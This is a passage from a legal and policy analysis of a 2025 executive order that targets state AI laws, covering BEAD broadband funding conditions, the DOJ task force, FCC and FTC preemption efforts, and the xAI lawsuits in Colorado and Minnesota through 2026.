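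The remaining $460 million is a harder case. Commerce could argue that California has no agreement for this money, so a condition announced before its release would not be retroactive. California could reply that Congress set the program's terms in 2021 and that NTIA has already allocated the money. California's better argument is that NTIA has no authority to add the condition. The 2021 statute lists several uses for BEAD money besides construction, such as helping people adopt broadband, and lets the head of NTIA approve others that serve the program's goals. But deciding how states may spend the money is different from excluding a state because of its laws on another subject. Bullock found nothing in the statute that seemed to give the government unlimited discretion to withhold BEAD funds for goals that have little to do with broadband.

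California would have trouble proving coercion. Its annual budget exceeds $300 billion, so $460 million is about 0.15 percent of it, far below the share that troubled the Court in *NFIB*. Smaller states would face more pressure. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". If they are right, the order would have the most influence in states whose politicians are already closest to Trump.

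If a federal agency offered California a new grant for AI data centers in 2027 and stated the AI condition in the announcement, California would know the terms and could decline. The condition would also be clearly linked to the grant's purpose. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Government that AI conditions on such funding would likely survive a state's challenge. The agency would still need authority from Congress, but some grant statutes leave agencies considerable discretion. Venzke's objection is weakest in this case, and his December statement, about changes to grants "after the fact", does not really cover it.

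### The administration's defense

The administration can reply that the order contains its own legal limits. Commerce may exclude states only as far as federal law allows, and its notice must be consistent with the BEAD statute. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, made this argument before a House subcommittee on June 30, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). She declined to "prejudge outcomes" and said the result of her agency's review would "comply with the law". The argument is a stronger defense of the order than of an actual refusal of funds, since NTIA would then have to show a court which statute allowed the refusal.

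Roth also spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI. The agency would probably connect the condition to BEAD's purpose by arguing that AI services need fast networks, so state laws that hold back AI also reduce the value of the networks BEAD pays for. Trump seems to have had a similar argument in mind, because he told Commerce to describe in its notice how "fragmented" state AI rules threaten BEAD-funded projects. A court might accept the connection, given how little the Supreme Court required in *Dole*, but it is loose, because a Colorado rule on hiring software does not make it harder to run a cable to a farm.

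Doris Matsui, the California Democrat who questioned Roth, answered that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Her objection is about who may set the terms, so an economic link between AI and broadband does not answer it. A condition about AI laws would also be non-statutory, yet NTIA criticized the Biden administration in its restructuring notice for "non-statutory burdens" on BEAD and promised to bring the program back to "statutory intent".

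The administration might also argue that states have no claim to the leftover money because its reforms produced the savings. Roth said in December 2025 that "these dollars belong to the American people", according to Fierce Network, a telecommunications news site. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly affirmed in February 2026 that states would keep their full allocations, including the non-deployment funds, in line with the 2021 law. The source is *BEAD* (2026), a summary of another outlet's story by the aggregator StreamingMeme. It doesn't make clear whether Lutnick meant to include states with onerous AI laws, but if he did, he conceded much of this argument.

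### What happened to the money in 2026

Commerce missed the March 11 deadline for both the list and the BEAD notice. Neither had appeared by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and a White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months. The BEAD condition depends on the list, so without it Commerce had no states to exclude. At the June hearing, Roth said her agency had made "no final decision" on the notice. She promised guidance on the non-deployment funds "this summer".

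On September 3, NTIA instead announced another round of construction money, for newly identified homes without service. It left other uses to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The next day, Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that this guidance would not come soon. States were still waiting on September 30, when Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) described senators' efforts to get an answer.

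No state appears to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law. In mid-June the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had carried out its threat to withhold funds. At the June hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, pointed out that only California and Illinois, two of "the bluest" states, still lacked an approved construction plan. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application, and NTIA approved both plans by the end of August. The episode only weakly supports Venzke's prediction of political abuse, because the delay was short and Barragán did not tie it to AI laws.

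The wait for the non-deployment funds affected states regardless of their AI laws, and Republicans complained about it too. In March, Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska and two Republican colleagues urged NTIA to hold another construction round, and Fischer later said she wanted to use leftover money for farm technology. Roth attributed the delay to caution about getting good results from the money. It isn't clear how much the unresolved AI condition contributed to the delay.

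No court seems to have ruled on the order's funding conditions either. A state would have difficulty suing before NTIA issues its notice, because judges usually want an actual decision to review. Bullock warned in 2025 that the mere prospect of losing BEAD money, or of waiting years for it, might discourage some states from passing AI laws. But the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that follows such legislation, told the Associated Press that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them sponsored by Republicans. Illinois legislators passed a frontier-model law almost unanimously while their state was still waiting for NTIA to approve its broadband plan.

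## The executive order's lawsuits and agency action against state laws

In the December order, Trump also prepared lawsuits and agency action against state laws, in addition to setting conditions on federal money. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force. He asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws.

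The ACLU's December 11 statement describes the task force, but its constitutional argument is about the funding conditions. Venzke had written about the FCC in July 2025, before the order existed. Most of the detailed objections to the lawsuits therefore come from other critics.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to staff, makes the Attorney General or a designee the chair and the Associate Attorney General the vice chair. Other members come from the department's leadership offices, the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, which handles the government's cases in the Supreme Court. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of minimal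 regulation. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful".

The order does not void any state law, and companies still have to comply unless a court rules otherwise. It also gives the government no new right to sue. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that opposes the order, explains in *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that the department must base each lawsuit on a federal statute or the Constitution. The department could already bring such cases before December, so the task force mainly gives them priority and staff.

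JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which the Commerce Department refers a state law to the Justice Department, the Justice Department sues, and a court issues an injunction. The referral turned out to be optional, because the Justice Department joined a case against Colorado in April 2026 while Commerce's list of onerous laws was still overdue.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

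The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause. It is the broadest theory available to the task force because it requires no federal AI statute, and Congress has not passed a general one.

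Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, promoted this theory in September 2025. It argued that some state AI laws may be unconstitutional because they impose high costs on developers in other states and bring small benefits within the state. In its view, states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, and Congress should regulate the development of models.

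A state law that favors the state's own businesses over outside competitors is almost always invalid. If a law treats both alike, courts apply a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, mainly so the boxes would identify them as Arizona fruit. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, and the Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

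The Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all of California's pork comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them, but argued that it controlled farming outside California. The Court held that a law is not invalid merely because it has large effects in other states. The justices divided on the *Pike* test. Five of the nine thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, believed judges could not weigh that burden against a moral benefit such as animal welfare.

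Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on Trump's order, argues that his strategy relies on an outdated view of the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult content because publishers could not practically tell which readers were in New York and would have had to follow its rule everywhere. Companies can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state. The Supreme Court recognized this change in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. But *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so its relevance to interstate commerce is the essay's own inference.

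The argument about location works well for a law on how a chatbot treats users in one state. It is less useful for California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they handle safety. A company can't easily train a separate model for California, and its published safety practices may take place in Texas.

The Justice Department could build its best case on that point by arguing that California is supervising model development across the country, that New York and Illinois are adding their own versions, and that most of the people protected from a catastrophe live elsewhere. Five justices took a similar burden seriously in *Ross*. Judges might also feel able to weigh the cost of duplicate paperwork, unlike animal welfare.

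California's SB 53 is hard to call protectionist because it applies equally to companies inside and outside the state, and several of the largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their headquarters there. It also mostly requires companies to write, publish and report information, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. The pork producers lost their case even though they had to change how farms in other states raised animals. California would probably win, though a court would want evidence about compliance costs, and a law that dictated how developers train their models would be more vulnerable.

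### Free speech and "truthful outputs"

Trump's complaints about "truthful outputs" and compelled disclosure rest largely on the First Amendment. xAI made a related claim when it sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, arguing that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

This argument is stronger for a chatbot that answers political questions than for software that scores loan applicants, because a lender uses the score to make a decision about someone. The arguments over compelled disclosure are more evenly balanced. Courts generally let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, sided with the social media company X against a state requirement to report how it defined and handled categories such as hate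 speech. The disclosures SB 53 requires fall somewhere between a product label and that kind of report.

The ACLU can't easily dismiss such claims, because it often makes them itself. It argued against the state in both cases that frame the Harvard essay, as a plaintiff in *Pataki* and by helping to represent the challengers in *Paxton*. A state AI law that restricted lawful speech could put the ACLU on the same side as an AI company.

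### Venzke's argument about the FCC

The order calls for the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's deadline is counted from the publication of Commerce's list, so the delay at Commerce pushed it back too.

Venzke argued in his July 2025 essay that Congress has given the FCC authority over specific technologies, including telephone service, radio spectrum and cable television, and that its powers outside those areas are limited. He told Bloomberg Government that the FCC has no authority over social media or the content of TV programs, "so it's really hard to see what authority the FCC has over AI".

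His essay does not name the court rulings behind this argument, but its descriptions fit several well-known ones. He wrote that courts had most recently pushed back on the FCC's regulation of broadband. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, ruling that the Communications Act did not allow the agency to regulate broadband providers the way it regulates telephone companies.

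Venzke also acknowledged rulings against his position that blocked state laws because of a "federal policy of nonregulation". These are probably two Eighth Circuit decisions about internet phone service. In 2007 the court upheld an FCC order that stopped Minnesota from regulating Vonage, an internet phone company, like an ordinary telephone company. The FCC had found that Vonage's calls within Minnesota could not practically be separated from its interstate calls. The court went further in 2018, in *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange*. It ruled that Charter's internet phone service was an "information service", a category that Congress had chosen to leave largely unregulated, and that Minnesota therefore could not regulate it.

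*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) supports the other side. The FCC had given up its power to impose net neutrality rules and then tried to stop states from adopting their own. The D.C. Circuit ruled that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law". When the Supreme Court declined to review the *Charter* decision the same year, Justice Clarence Thomas questioned whether a policy of nonregulation counts as federal law.

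The strongest case for the FCC starts from the Communications Act's definition of an information service, which covers the capability for "generating", "transforming" or "processing" information via telecommunications. An online chatbot seems to fit that definition. If the *Charter* decision applies to it, states may not be able to regulate it even though the FCC does not regulate it either. State attorneys general gave this argument some help in December 2025, when a bipartisan group told the FCC that AI covers many information services beyond the agency's jurisdiction, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. The FCC could accept that description and rely on the Eighth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Minnesota and six other states.

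Even so, the theory does not support the disclosure standard for AI models that Trump asked for. That standard is a regulation, and a policy of leaving a technology unregulated can't give the FCC authority to regulate it. At most, such a policy could help the FCC remove state rules without replacing them. Venzke's reply about the Vonage case is also persuasive, because internet calls were inseparable from a service the FCC already regulated, whereas hiring software and image generators have little to do with telephone calls.

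According to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), FCC chairman Brendan Carr has suggested a narrower route through Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC preempt state rules that effectively prohibit telecommunications service. This might work against a state law that stopped a phone company from using AI to run its network. The attorneys general replied that laws on deepfakes, AI-set rents and chatbot disclosures are not "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks". Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman suggested to Bloomberg Government that the FCC might also examine state labeling rules for AI-generated election ads on television. Venzke's conclusion is sound for AI in general, but it leaves room for preemption in narrow cases like these.

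In December 2025, Carr promised a proceeding and said "We're open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. There is no clear sign that the FCC had opened the proceeding by December 2026.

### The FTC's proposal

The FTC got further, voting 2–0 in July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, about four months after the order's deadline. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC reasons that consumers expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward some other goal. The FTC argues that if a state law requires that deception, Section 5 preempts the law by implication.

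The FTC's main example is Colorado. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the state had already repealed the law at the center of the dispute. The FTC also objected to the replacement because it may let Colorado hold AI companies liable when customers use their products to discriminate.

A company can usually obey both the state law and Section 5 by telling the truth, which makes preemption harder to argue. If a developer adjusts its lending software so that it rejects fewer qualified applicants of one race, and clearly informs the banks that buy it, the developer has complied with the state's rule without deceiving anyone. The FTC could answer that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5 because liability encourages adjustments that are hard to explain fully. That is a weaker basis for preemption than a direct conflict, and courts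 no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of its statute.

The proposal may also raise the free speech problem that Trump attributed to the states. According to Arnold & Porter, companies may argue that vague terms such as "objectivity" would let officials decide which AI outputs are acceptable. The FTC would probably reply that it is only policing misleading commercial claims. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final statement.

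### The cases in Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department asked to join xAI's Colorado lawsuit on April 24. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the state's original AI Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". The objection to the exemption is stronger, because the Supreme Court has become very skeptical of racial preferences. The objection to the basic duty would reach much further, because federal employment law has long made employers liable for some unintended disparities and so might be unconstitutional too.

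The Justice Department did not use the dormant Commerce Clause. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint left out the act's possible interstate effects and that its press release did not mention the task force. The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work under the order (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). This may explain why the Associated Press wrote in June, in the story carried by ABC News, that the White House had given no indication of going to court under the order.

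On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the Colorado act. The judge had not decided whether the act was constitutional, though the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the pause as a court blocking the law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general had jointly asked to suspend deadlines in the case. Companies would be safe from penalties for violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

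Colorado replaced the act on May 14. The lawsuit may have sped this up, since legislators had not yet introduced a bill around the time of the joint motion, according to StateScoop. But the governor's working group had delivered its draft the month before, and the session was due to end in mid-May, so legislators had reason to hurry anyway.

The link to Trump's order is clearer in Minnesota. The state's nearly unanimous ban on "nudification" technology, which produces realistic nude images of real people, carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI and cited the December order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department objected that Minnesota's definition of "intimate part" was broader than the federal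 one and could cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

That example may help xAI show that the law restricts harmless speech. But it does not show that federal law preempts the state law, because a state law can be broader than a federal one without conflicting with it. The filing is also hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target laws protecting children and consumers. A nonprofit that studies online abuse estimated that xAI's Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

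Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes him calling the law "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology". Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

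Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department formed another group in November, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. It isn't clear how this group relates to the Litigation Task Force.

### More threat than force?

Five days after Trump signed the order, the Brennan Center called it "little more than political theater". The center's legal analysis has held up fairly well. As of December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against a state AI law, and no court seems to have struck down such a law on the order's legal theories. The department backed two challenges, but xAI had sued first in both, so the disputes would probably have reached court without Trump.

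The Brennan Center was too confident about the state laws, however. It wrote that virtually all of them were likely on solid legal ground, partly because the unchallenged laws had so far survived industry lawyers' scrutiny. Companies may have many reasons to wait before suing, and within eight months of that analysis xAI had challenged three state laws: California's on training-data disclosure, Colorado's AI Act and Minnesota's nudification ban. Federal support for a lawsuit also matters before any final ruling, because the state has to spend more on its defense and may prefer to settle or rewrite the law.

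There is less evidence that the order discouraged legislators. The increase in AI bills in 2026 suggests it did not stop them, and the Associated Press (AP) found both Republican- and Democratic-led states restricting how chatbots interact with people, especially children. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's frontier-model bill, told the AP that her state was "pretty independent". Her bill went beyond California's law by requiring outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety policies.

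Legislators moved toward narrower bills and away from broad liability for biased AI, roughly as the administration wanted. But governors had already vetoed or otherwise stopped several broader proposals because they thought them too hard on the industry. The order may have strengthened that trend. It may also have led some legislators not to introduce bills at all, which would leave little public record.
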